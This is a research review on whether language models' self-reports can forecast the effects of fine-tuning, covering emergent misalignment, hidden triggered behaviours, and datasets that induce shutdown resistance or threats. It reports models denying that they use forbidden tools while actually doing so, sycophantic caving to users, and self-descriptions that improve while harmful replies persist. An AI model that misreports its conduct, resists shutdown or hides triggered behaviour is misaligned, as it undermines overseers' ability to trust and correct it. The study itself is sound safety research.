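Asking a model about "you" changes its answer but does not make it more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. When they could see the evaluation items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is desirable, models gave themselves higher rates than AI agents in general.

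Blandfort and Pawar compared the individual replies to see why. A model's replies about what it would do often give a policy, such as "I would not", and a rate of exactly 0%. The same model's replies about a typical assistant more often estimate a frequency. In the caving test, self-reports were on average 8 points too low, and answers about agents in general were 5 points too high.

A constant shift like this does not harm a fitted relation, as long as the shift is the same before and after training. But if a model denies the behaviour in every answer, no relation can be fitted, because the answers don't vary.

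This happened on the test of forbidden tools, where every model answered 0% for every setting when asked from a description, but their actual rate averaged 42%. An informally worded prompt got one model to stop denying the behaviour, but other models given the same prompt flatly denied it or gave noisy answers. Describing the test more explicitly could make the answers worse. On the exam that rewarded wrong answers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's mean answer fell from 75% to 0% once the question spelled out the behaviour.

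For the forbidden tools, asking about AI agents in general gave a correlation of 0.26, and asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour gave 0.21. The company could fit a line to the answers about agents in general. The comparisons only rank the situations, so the company couldn't use them to detect a change in the overall level of the behaviour.

### What a weak correlation does to the forecast

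A straight line fitted to one predictor explains a share of the variance equal to the square of its correlation with the outcome. In the snack experiment, the plain question had a correlation of 0.75, so it explains about 56% of the variance. A model's own answers with the items in view had a correlation of 0.24, so they explain about 6%. Compared with predicting the average rate every time, the typical error would be about 34% smaller using the plain question and about 3% smaller using the model's own answers.

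The comparison is only indicative, because 0.24 is an average over many models and evaluations. If one model's answers correlate with its behaviour at 0.5 and another's at −0.5, the average is zero, yet a separate line fitted to each would explain a quarter of the variance. Some models did show a negative relation, rating themselves most firm on the subjects where they caved most. When Blandfort and Pawar let each method learn its sign from the data, one method improved from 0.23 to 0.35 on caving, but most methods did slightly worse overall. Hidden negative relations therefore don't explain much of the weakness, and unstable replies don't explain it either, since the answers had a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95.

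The company mainly wants the average effect of its training, and errors in single subjects partly cancel in an average. But it must still estimate the slope. With *n* settings, the standard error of the slope, as a fraction of the slope itself, is

√[(1 − r²) / (r²(n − 2))]

Suppose the company uses all 57 MMLU subjects and forecasts from the line that caving will fall by 8 points. With a correlation of 0.75, the standard error is 12% of the slope, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a fall of about 10. With a correlation of 0.24, the standard error is 55% of the slope, and the interval runs from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 17. The company would need about 21 times as many subjects to get the same precision with the weaker correlation as with the stronger one.

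The correlation for caving was 0.37, which is better than average. The same calculation then gives a fall of between 3 and 13 points, so at least the direction would be clear. But all these intervals assume invariance, which is harder to defend when the answers explain so little. If most of the variation in caving comes from causes that the answers don't reflect, training can change those causes and shift the whole line without changing any answer.

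### What a generic answer can and cannot forecast

Suppose a model's caving rate in subject *j* is

Y_j = c_j + s_j

where c_j is the average rate among assistants and s_j is this model's departure from it. An answer that only reflects knowledge of assistants in general can track c_j but not s_j. This is still useful when c_j varies a lot. If most assistants cave more in law than in chemistry, a generic answer can identify law as a weak spot in an assistant that nobody has tested.

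A generic answer can also forecast the effect of changing the situation. In the snack experiment, the people who answered the hypothetical questions were not the buyers, so the method relied on what typical people would do at the new price, which the question mentioned. Similarly, a model could forecast the effect of an angrier user from information about how assistants in general respond, without any information specific to itself.

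When the company puts the same question to the old and new versions, only the weights differ. If both versions describe assistants in general rather than themselves, they will tend to give the same answer, so mean H(1) − mean H(0) will be close to zero. The method will then forecast little or no change, whatever the training did. The line could still fit the old data well, so a good fit would not rule out this problem.

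If the question described the planned training, the model could again answer from generic knowledge. Suppose that training for agreeableness raises caving by 10 points in most assistants but by 25 in the company's, because of something in its earlier training. A model that knew only the general pattern could predict 10 points of the increase but would miss the other 15.

Before retraining, the company could check whether its assistant's answers are generic by comparing them with another assistant's measured caving rates. If the answers fit those rates as well as they fit its own assistant's, there is little reason to think that they are about its own assistant. After retraining, it could measure caving on a few subjects and see whether the answers changed on the same subjects as the behaviour.

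The cross-model baseline has the same limitation as a generic answer, because it reflects only what the other models share with the target. Its correlation of 0.53 shows that it can identify the settings where an existing model is likely to misbehave, but not that it can forecast the effect of training. A cross-model forecast of that effect requires training and measuring other models, as Hunter and colleagues did. Blandfort and Pawar use the baseline to separate shared from model-specific behaviour, not as a standard that self-prediction must beat. A developer who has no measurements of other models may reasonably settle for asking the target model.

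### How far the two studies disagree

Binder and colleagues conclude that models can have privileged access to their own behaviour, while Blandfort and Pawar find that models' self-descriptions are mostly generic. Much of the difference comes from what each study asked. Binder and colleagues asked about a model's reply to a single prompt. If the model can begin to form that reply internally, the information is available while it answers the question. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates over many situations, so a model working out the answer by simulation would have to simulate many replies and average them.

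This does not explain everything, because the models still had almost no self-advantage when Blandfort and Pawar showed them the test items, asked about one item at a time and averaged the answers themselves. In that setup, a model could have simulated its response to each item. The studies also differed in training. Binder and colleagues' models, too, predicted themselves poorly before they had practised on thousands of examples. When Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training on four models, the models got better at predicting single replies but not broadly better at predicting rates.

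The studies also used different outsiders. In *Looking Inward*, the outsider learned from examples of the target's replies, and a better learner might have extracted more from them. Blandfort and Pawar argue that the measured behaviour of other models is a stronger control. It works well for behaviour that models share, but it can't show how well an outsider could learn one model's peculiarities, which *Looking Inward* tested.

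The two studies had similar results on caving. Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o could predict Llama's changes of answer as well as Llama could, even though Llama had been trained on its own record. Blandfort and Pawar found that asking models about assistants in general worked as well as asking them about themselves.

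## Asking a model what training would do, or has done, to it

The company can question the assistant before or after the training change. Researchers have tried both, mostly with training whose effects spread far beyond the training examples.

### Training that spreads

Fine-tuning can change more than the kind of reply it rewards, so reading the training data may not be enough to forecast its effects. The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant's code contained security holes. The models wrote insecure code afterwards, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful replies to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear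 after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, so a forecaster who checked only for security holes would have wrongly predicted it for the teaching material.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, reproduced some stranger cases. One model learned to slip a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes, and then gave dangerous advice on other questions that mentioned the sea. Another was trained only to answer numbers with the names of formerly German cities, such as Danzig, but it began to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history, although the training data contained no nationalist text.

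Putting some of the training examples in the prompt and asking an unrelated question is easier than fine-tuning, but it is a poor way to forecast such effects outside the domain of the examples. Within that domain, prompting and fine-tuning often have similar effects. Early attempts to produce emergent misalignment by prompting failed: a model that had read insecure code in its prompt still answered other questions normally.

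The failure is not universal. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same harmful answers in different formats: as demonstrations, evidence, the assistant's earlier replies or tool output. Demonstrations raised broad misalignment by 30 to 32 percentage points in one susceptible Gemini model, but other models were less affected. A company that used prompting to forecast the effects of training would therefore have to know in advance whether its model was susceptible and which format to use.

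The company could also show the model the training examples and ask for a forecast in words. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model read 100 training examples, the definition of a failure such as sycophancy or deception, ten sample test questions and its own failure rate before training. It then estimated the probability that the fine-tuning would significantly increase that rate.

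Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts by AUROC, which is the chance that a case where the failure increased gets a higher forecast than a case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The models' forecasts about themselves scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Frontier models' forecasts about the same five targets scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so the task may be hard for any model.

### Training a model to forecast itself

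One research team, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tried to teach a model this skill. They wanted it to answer the question "how would I reply to this if you trained me on examples like these?" Each training step used two areas of advice, for example careers and finance:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad career advice, then ask the copy a question about finance. Its reply, perhaps "go all-in on the stock market", is the correct answer to the forecasting question.
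2. Show the original model some of the career examples in its prompt, followed by the same finance question. At first it tends to reply as it always would, for instance by refusing to give unethical advice.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that its reply moves towards the copy's.

If this works, examples in the prompt come to have the effect on the model's replies that training on them would have had.

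The team split 100 areas of advice in half. Pairing each of the first 50 areas with every area in that half, including itself, gave 2,500 pairs for training the forecaster. These pairs needed only 50 fine-tuned copies, because one copy can answer questions in every area. The team tested the forecaster on the other 7,500 of the 10,000 possible pairs, each of which contained at least one new area.

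A separate model rated replies for evilness from 0 to 100. For each pair, the team compared the rating of the forecast reply with that of the reply from the model they had really fine-tuned:

error = √(mean of (forecast rating − actual rating)²)

An error of 10 means that forecasts typically missed by about 10 points.

They compared the forecaster with three baselines. The simplest was the original model with the examples in its prompt. The other two used real results, but each left out half of the information. One used the behaviour of fine-tuned copies on finance questions in general, without taking into account which training each copy had received. A company would be predicting this way if it could afford to train only one assistant and assumed any other training would have the same effect. The last baseline used the training area but not the area of the question.

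With Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), the forecaster beat all three baselines on every kind of new pair. With Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion), it had a larger error than both baselines that used real results, partly because the small model's forecast ratings had a different spread from the real ones. Correlation is unaffected by such differences, and by that measure the forecaster beat one of these two baselines but still lost to the other, which ignored the training.

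That failure is weak evidence about how well small models forecast. The baseline that ignored the training was nearly perfect at this size, so it hardly mattered which area the team had trained a copy on, and there was almost nothing to forecast.

The team points out a different weakness in the successful result with the 4-billion-parameter model. Once you know that training on bad advice in one area leads to bad advice in others, the remaining cases are easy to guess. The team therefore built a second set from trivial beliefs and preferences, such as how many books a person reads in a year or how they apologise. They report good results on Qwen3-14B, measured by both error and correlation. But these effects were guessable too. For example, a model that had learned to name "artist" as its dream job also tended to handle stress with creative activities.

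The team acknowledges that they never tested the method on an effect that a person couldn't have foreseen. They tried to create some, using historical figures, broad personas and several published cases, but no model of up to 14 billion parameters produced one. In one informal test with the German cities, a fine-tuned model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor. The untrained model, shown the examples, named Ukraine and Russia. The forecaster changed these answers to Belgium and Montenegro, and got both wrong.

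They suspected that their models were too small, but later work makes this less likely. Kutsyk and Zieliński got the German cities effect from a 14-billion-parameter model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. They ran an automated search for ordinary-looking sets of about 150 examples that would induce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. The search produced 6,575 datasets, and 72% of these also induced the behaviour in all five other models tested. The effects are often small, and some disappear when the same model is fine-tuned again. Even so, the collection supplies the hard cases that the self-forecasting experiment lacked, and Ye and colleagues suggest using it to train forecasters.

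### A correction inside the model

The economists' method uses a fitted line to correct the answers after they are given, whereas training in the self-forecasting experiment changes the model's weights until the answers themselves are correct.

Further training can help even when no regression could use the model's original answers, such as "0%" for every subject, because it can teach the model to give different answers for different subjects. But the forecaster needs labels from dozens of completed training runs, whereas the company can fit a line using only the measured choices of its present assistant.

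The company would also find it harder to tell when to distrust the forecast. With a fitted line, a plot of the answers shows when overlap is poor, but with a trained forecaster there is no equally simple sign that a type of training is unlike those it learned from.

The company should also keep a forecaster of this kind separate from the assistant it deploys. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, the fine-tuning also changed that behaviour. Their Gemma model barely changed, but their Llama model changed most, and its answers afterwards partly described its behaviour before fine-tuning. The self-forecasting experiment avoids this problem because its labels come from copies of the original model, so its forecasts are about the original. They would be less reliable for a model that had been trained to forecast.

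The experiment can't show that the forecaster draws on knowledge of itself, because the team did not train a different model on the same labels for comparison, as Binder and colleagues did for single replies. If a different model predicted equally well, the company could train one forecaster for several assistants, which might be the better result in practice.

### Asking after the training

The other approach is to train first and then ask. The best-known example is *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. In its main experiment, they fine-tuned models on choices between a safe option and a risky one, such as a guaranteed $50 and a gamble that pays either $150 or nothing. The training replies were single letters, and nothing in the data described the chooser as bold or cautious. Models that had learned to take risks still described themselves later as risk-seeking. Cocola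 (2025) describes this experiment and repeats part of it.

Cocola fine-tuned four versions of GPT-4o, training one to prefer risky options and one to prefer safe options on each of two of their datasets. The first dataset contained short, varied scenarios about investments, meme-themed ventures or galaxies to explore, and the second contained only lotteries with random probabilities and payoffs. On new test questions, all four models chose the kind of option they had been trained to prefer.

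Cocola then told each model that it had been fine-tuned to have a certain attitude when choosing between two options, and asked it 100 times to name that attitude in one word. The risk-seeking model trained on stories most often answered "bold". The models trained on lotteries gave noisier answers, and their most common word was "optimistic" whether they had learned to seek risk or to avoid it. Ratings from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 10 (completely risk-seeking) showed the same contrast.

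Training on stories also changed more than the models' attitude to risk. The risk-seeking version became more likely to prefer a fast-paced career and "alternative conspiracy media". Cocola next trained a model to seek risk and then to avoid it, and found that its risk-taking and these wider preferences rose and fell together. The link was weaker with the lotteries.

Cocola suggests that the self-descriptions are tied to this change of persona. On that reading, the story-trained model takes on a bolder character more than it observes its own choices, and that character affects everything it says, including what it says about itself. The evidence is thin, since it comes from four models and two datasets, but the lottery results are a clear warning to anyone forecasting behaviour from answers, because the models' choices changed while their self-descriptions hardly differed. If the company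 trained its assistant on something equally formulaic, the assistant's caving rate might change while its answers stayed the same.

Self-description is also weaker for behaviour that appears only under a narrow condition, or trigger, as Kutsyk and Zieliński report from earlier work. Caving is conditional because it happens only when a user objects. The company knows this condition and can describe it in the question, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem can't do.

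Kutsyk and Zieliński tried to make models report such hidden behaviour without a hint. Their method adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to the fine-tuned model. They run the model on up to 500 of its training prompts and an equal number of ordinary prompts, and record its internal activity just before each reply. The average difference in activity between the two sets of prompts gives a direction that represents what the training taught. They then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model completes sentences such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". A further term in the training objective keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English. Without it, a model that has learned to switch into French may reply in French.

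Eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without, answered 100 general questions about themselves. Each version answered every question five times. A question counted as a hit if at least one of the five replies named the target behaviour.

| | Kutsyk and Zieliński's method | Introspection Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Average hit rate | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Lowest hit rate in any version | Above 0.10 | 0.00 |
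| Share of all replies that named a wrong behaviour | 0.29 | 0.59 |

Introspection Adapters, the earlier method in the right-hand column, trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours and then applies it to new models. Its results depended heavily on how the new model was fine-tuned. For one behaviour, inserting French phrases, it scored 1.00 on two versions and 0.10 on a third that had learned that behaviour with different training settings.

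The hit rate is a generous measure because only one of five replies has to name the behaviour. If each reply had a 20% chance of doing so, independently of the others, five tries would produce a hit 67% of the time. The reduction in wrong reports may also be smaller than the table shows. When independent raters checked the labels, the older method named wrong behaviours 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as the new one, rather than twice as often.

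The adapter's direction comes from the training data, so Kutsyk and Zieliński tested whether its reports only summarise that data. They trained a separate adapter at each of five points during one fine-tuning run, in which the model was learning to switch into French after a trigger. They measured learning as the difference in how French the replies were with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the difference was 0.26 or less, and rose above 0.50 once the difference reached 0.70. The data were the same throughout, so the reports must depend partly on what the model had learned.

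The reports stayed near zero while the behaviour was partly present, then jumped, so they would do little to help the company tell a caving rate of 10% from one of 25%. They also often described the right behaviour but in invented circumstances. An auditor could still use them to decide what to test next, but forecasting requires a number that rises with the behaviour, which these methods weren't built to provide.

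### Forecasts that don't ask the model

A developer always has the training data, so any method that questions the model has to compete with methods that read the data instead.

One group tried to predict from the training data how fine-tuning would shift a model's values. They measured values with 43,960 user queries, each of which set two of 265 values against each other. For every training example, they took the difference between the model's internal activity for the reply in the dataset and for the reply it would naturally have given. They averaged these differences over the dataset and calculated how far the average pointed towards each value. They also tried one variant based on the gradients used in training and another based on a separate model's representation of the text.

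The predicted changes mostly correlated positively with the actual ones, but the researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive. Many values rose and fell with the model's general readiness to refuse requests, so someone who knew only whether refusals would become more or less common could have explained much of the shift. The method also ranks the values by how much they will change but doesn't estimate the size of any change.

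The method failed in one case where the researchers trained a model on pairs of replies, with the safer reply in each pair marked as preferred. For such pairs, the method compares the two replies with each other, so it predicted that the model would become safer. The model became less safe, because even the preferred replies were less safe than those it would have given without the training. The company could make the same mistake with a dataset that rewards polite disagreement over rude disagreement, if its assistant already disagrees more firmly than either reply does.

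Data-based forecasts have done better on emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training data. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's reply tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. The −0.73 is inflated because it comes from the layer of each network where the relation was strongest, although the relation held across many layers. Distance helps predict which prompts will get the most evil replies, but not how evil those replies will be.

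*From Data to Behavior* does try to forecast the size of the effect. The method averages the model's internal responses to the training examples, adds that average to the untrained model's computation, and then asks the modified model the test questions. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it forecast that data with a hidden bias towards pandas would produce that bias in 23.2% of replies. The true figure after fine-tuning was 63.4%, so the forecast was again right about the direction but wrong about the size. For two smaller models, each forecast reportedly took between 7 and 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

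Another approach is to give the data to a person or a strong language model and ask what training on it will do. Ye and colleagues showed 21 machine-learning researchers datasets from their collection and asked which of the eight behaviours each would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right half the time, because many datasets induce several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials, but much of its lead came from answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. Giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did. If only the behaviour the search aimed for counts as correct, the researchers scored 21%, GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, and guessing 12.5%.

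Chen and colleagues used a language model as an auditor to read the dataset and score how coherently it would push a model towards the failure in question, and how broadly towards misbehaviour of any kind. They combined these scores in a regression with how often that failure had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs on other models, and how often the target model showed it before training. They fitted the regression on 12 weaker models and tested it on the five stronger ones, with datasets that were not used in the fitting.

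| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model's failure rate before training, alone | 0.410 |
| Target model's forecast about itself | 0.448 |
| Best frontier model, asked directly | 0.653 |
| A language model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the regression's four inputs | 0.785 |
| Regression on the same four inputs | 0.801 |

The last two rows have similar AUROCs, but AUROC only measures whether a forecaster puts the cases in the right order. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), also penalises probabilities that are too high or too low, so lower is better. The regression scored 0.134 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, so someone who knew that rate and forecast 22% every time would have scored about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than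 this constant forecast despite ordering the cases well, while the regression did better using the same four numbers. This is the best evidence so far that an outside correction helps when the question is about a training change.

### The complete procedure

A full test of the economists' method on a language model would use the fitted relation to forecast the model's choices after a training change left out of the fit, then compare the forecast with its measured choices. A short literature search found no study that does all of this, though one may well exist.

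The regression by Chen and colleagues comes closest. Its fourth input, the failure rate before training, is calculated from the model's answers to hypothetical questions. The model reads a short scenario, such as one in which a user wants praise for putting all their savings into risky investments, and picks one of four replies. Chen and colleagues put this rate into an equation fitted outside the model and test the equation's predictions on training changes they did not use to fit it.

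But they forecast the same model's answers to the same multiple-choice questions after training. Those answers don't show whether its conduct changed, and the two can differ. When they used their forecasts to filter training data, the resulting models chose fewer bad answers in most cases, but in long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

The regression also uses only the answers from before training, while the economists' second step needs answers for the state after it. The answers it does use contributed little, and the regression relied almost entirely on how broadly the auditor thought the data pushed towards misbehaviour. Used alone, the answers ranked cases slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because a model that already chooses many bad answers has less room to get worse.

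Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested similar predictions, but about changes to the prompt rather than to training. They asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer, then checked the models' actual answers. In one case, GPT-5.5 said that its answer to an arithmetic problem would stay the same if a misleading sentence were added, but the sentence moved it from the correct 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials. Reinforcement learning on such questions improved predictions in three families of models, with some transfer to new kinds of question. Tests across models suggested that the gains did not reliably come from privileged access.

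| Study | Forecasts from the model's own answers | Relation fitted outside the model | Tested on an unseen training change | Outcome is an observed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Partly, as one of four inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| The self-forecasting experiment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Existing techniques could fill the gap. Researchers could repeat the fine-tuning runs of Chen and colleagues, ask each model before and after fine-tuning how often it would cave or deceive, and measure those rates in ordinary conversations. They could fit the relation between the models' answers and the measured rates on some datasets and test it on the rest. The forecast would have to beat both an auditor that reads only the training data and a baseline built from the other models' measured changes. Measuring behaviour in the conversations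 would take most of the effort.

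## When the relation survives further training or a new version

Training changes the assistant that both answers the hypothetical questions and makes the choices, whereas a higher price doesn't change the shopper. So a line fitted to the old version's data is reliable for the new version only if the relation between answers and choices stays the same after training.

Bernheim and colleagues compare answers to hypothetical questions to statistical surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome of interest. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes only if the drug has no other way of causing or preventing them. Similarly, the assistant's answers predict how training will affect caving only if the whole effect also shows up in the answers, in the usual proportion.

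### The Lucas critique

Economists met a similar problem in the 1970s, when they used large statistical models of the economy to compare government policies. They estimated coefficients, such as how much spending rises with income, from past data and then used the same equations to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that these coefficients come from people's decision rules, which depend on what people expect. A policy that changes what people have reason to expect will also change the coefficients.

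One of his examples is consumer spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed share *k* of their lasting income and largely ignore temporary ups and downs. A regression of spending on current income then has the slope

k × Var(lasting income) / [Var(lasting income) + Var(temporary income)]

Suppose *k* is 0.9 and lasting differences make up two thirds of the variation in income, so the slope is 0.6. The government then sends every household a single payment of $1,000. The equation forecasts that each household will spend an extra $600, but the theory implies that it will spend very little of the money, because the payment is temporary. The estimate of 0.6 was correct for the mix of income changes households had experienced before.

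Lucas said explicitly that his objection does not depend on estimation error. Even a perfectly estimated relation can fail, because the new policy may change the true relation. Good short-term forecasts are therefore no evidence that a model can evaluate a new policy. Likewise, a line that accurately predicts the old assistant's caving in new subjects has been tested only on the old assistant.

The analogy is inexact because households change their behaviour when their expectations change, while training changes an assistant's weights directly, whatever the assistant expects. Bernheim and colleagues also partly answer Lucas by relating choices to motivations, a relation that should be more stable than one between choices and policies. That stability is plausible when the price of a snack changes, but under training it depends on what the training does.

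### What training can change

In the invented example, the old version's mean answer was 20%, its caving rate was 30%, and the fitted line was 0.14 + 0.8H. The new version's mean answer was 10%, so its forecast caving rate was 22%. But several different changes could have caused the mean answer to fall.

| What the training changed (invented data) | New mean answer | Forecast caving rate | Actual caving rate | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
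|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and choices together, along the old line | 10% | 22% | 22% | 0 points | 8 points |
| Both, but half of the fall in answers is only reporting | 10% | 22% | 26% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Only the answers | 10% | 22% | 30% | 8 points | 0 points |
| Only the choices | 20% | 30% | 22% | 8 points | 8 points |

In the second row, the answers fell by 10 points, 5 of them because of a real change in behaviour. Caving therefore falls by 0.8 × 5, or 4 points. The line predicts a fall of 0.8 × 10, or 8 points, because it uses only the total change in the answers.

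This row is also the break-even point. If more than half of the fall in answers reflects only a change in how the model reports its behaviour, the company would predict more accurately by ignoring the answers and assuming that nothing changed.

The slope can change too, and a company that checks only the average forecast could miss it. Suppose the new version's true line is 0.18 + 0.4H. At the mean answer of 10%, both this line and the old one give 22%, so the average forecast is right. But the old line's forecast is too low for law (18% against an actual 20%) and too high for medicine (28% against an actual 25%).

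**Answers and choices together.** The fitted relation can handle training that shifts a model's answers and choices together. Such a joint shift is most plausible when the training consists of varied examples of the behaviour itself, such as conversations in which an assistant holds its ground on many subjects. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained two models to pick depressive or paranoid reactions to everyday events, such as an invitation to a party. The models were trained to output a single digit, with no explanation. Afterwards, their answers to clinical questionnaires and their completions of phrases like "I feel" shifted in the same direction. But the training choices were themselves replies to described situations, so the experiment links one kind of answer to another and does not measure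 conduct.

Further training could change the assistant's answers to the hypothetical questions without changing its behaviour. Training on self-descriptions could do this, for example if the company added texts in which the assistant explains that it stands by correct answers. Training on refusals could also do it. If the assistant learns to reject any suggestion that it might misbehave, its answers could drop to 0% in every subject while it still gives in to users who push back.

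Narrow, formulaic training may change a model's choices without changing how it describes itself. In Cocola's lottery experiment, the models' choices changed while their self-descriptions hardly differed. Reinforcement learning on long tasks may have the same effect if the assistant never describes itself during them.

Better self-knowledge would make the forecast wrong, because it would change the link between the assistant's answers and its behaviour. Suppose the company trained the assistant to predict its own behaviour, and it learned to do so perfectly. An answer of 10% would then mean a caving rate of 10%, but the line fitted before this training would still convert it to 22%.

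The link between a model's answers and its behaviour may also differ from one behaviour to another. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that a very small addition to a model's weights was enough for it to describe a newly learned behaviour accurately, but that this ability was specific to a domain, with separate internal representations for different tasks. If a model's answers still match its behaviour after training on risk-taking, that is therefore only weak evidence that they would still match after training on caving.

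### Answers that improved more than behaviour

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) measured models' answers and behaviour through two successive training changes. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, either of which can make a model broadly harmful. They then tried to repair the models by training them on correct answers or secure code.

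At each stage, the models chose between a harmless and a harmful option in hypothetical scenarios. They also replied to 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and another model scored those replies. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the figures below are averages over the three model sizes.

| Stage | Harmful option chosen in hypothetical scenarios | Harmfulness of replies |
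|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| After repair with correct answers | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| After insecure code | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| After repair with secure code | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Both measures rose during the harmful training. After the repair training on trivia, the hypothetical choices looked almost as good as the original models', but the replies were still far more harmful than before the harmful training.

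A forecaster could have drawn a line through the first two rows (roughly 0.07 + 0.70H) and used it to predict the result of the trivia repair. An answer of 0.09 gives a forecast of 0.13, but the actual value was 0.43. Assuming the repair had done nothing would have been slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.28 instead of 0.30. The same procedure would have worked better for code, where the forecast was 0.15 and the actual value was 0.24.

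The table also shows a direct violation of invariance, since no single rising line can fit both the models repaired on trivia and the models trained on insecure code. The repaired models chose the harmful option less often (0.09 against 0.19), but their replies were slightly more harmful (0.43 against 0.39).

Three things limit what can be concluded from these numbers. Each line is based on only two averages, whereas the economists' method would use many settings. The gap was also mostly in the smaller models, and harmfulness in the full-size GPT-4.1 fell to 0.18 after the trivia repair. Finally, the score counts only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, so it can stay high after most replies have become harmless. A model that gives a harmful reply one time in twenty will give at least one harmful reply in ten tries about 40% of the time.

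Vaugrante and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion and recommend self-reports as a supplement to behavioural tests. Across all 15 model versions, the hypothetical choices and the harmfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.90. This supports using the answers to tell a badly damaged model from a sound one, but it is much weaker support for using them to judge how far a repair has worked, which is closer to what the company wants to know.

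A new prompt can also change a model's answers without changing its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) instructed twelve models to adopt various personas. An agreeable persona strongly raised the models' self-rated agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had no detectable effect on sycophancy (0.03, p = 0.67), measured by how often a model changed its view on a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. These dilemmas have no correct answer, and a prompt is not a training change. Still, the company should worry about a similar result, in which an assistant describes itself as more agreeable but gives in no more often than before.

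Han and colleagues also compared six models before and after the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The trained versions rated themselves about half a standard deviation more agreeable and a full standard deviation less neurotic. The study can't show whether their behaviour changed to match, because only the trained versions took the behavioural tests.

The trained versions' answers also varied about 40% less when the researchers repeated the questions. This can change the relation between answers and behaviour, because noise in the answers flattens a fitted line. A line fitted on the old, noisier answers will be too flat for the new ones.

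### Behaviour that the old version never showed

Sometimes nothing in the old version's data shows what the training will bring out. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such cases deliberately. They first trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated habits. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of only one habit, such as the rubber-duck style.

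The models did not show the second habit in any test reply after training on the documents. After the fine-tuning, they showed it in 23% to 93% of replies, depending on the model and the character. The model trained on Ducky began urging users to let their friendships fade. Models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents did not show the habit.

A relation fitted to the old version could not have forecast this. If the old version never shows a behaviour in any setting, every observed rate is zero, so the fitted line is flat at zero. It then gives a forecast of 0% for the new version whatever the new version answers, even if the answer is 90%. Bernheim and colleagues assume that new treatments don't create new motivations, but this training did something very much like creating one.

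The effect also depended on which habit was trained. When Hahm and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the habit from the documents, the hidden habit appeared in 49% to 93% of replies. It appeared in at most 10% when they trained the model on a similar habit that the documents did not mention, such as explaining science like a teacher. A developer could therefore test a forecasting method on several training changes, find no problem, and then make the one change that brings out the hidden habit.

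Couplings can also form in a chain. The researchers added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After training in the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of replies to questions that tested for it. No document had linked rubber ducks with whisky, so reading each one separately would not have revealed the connection.

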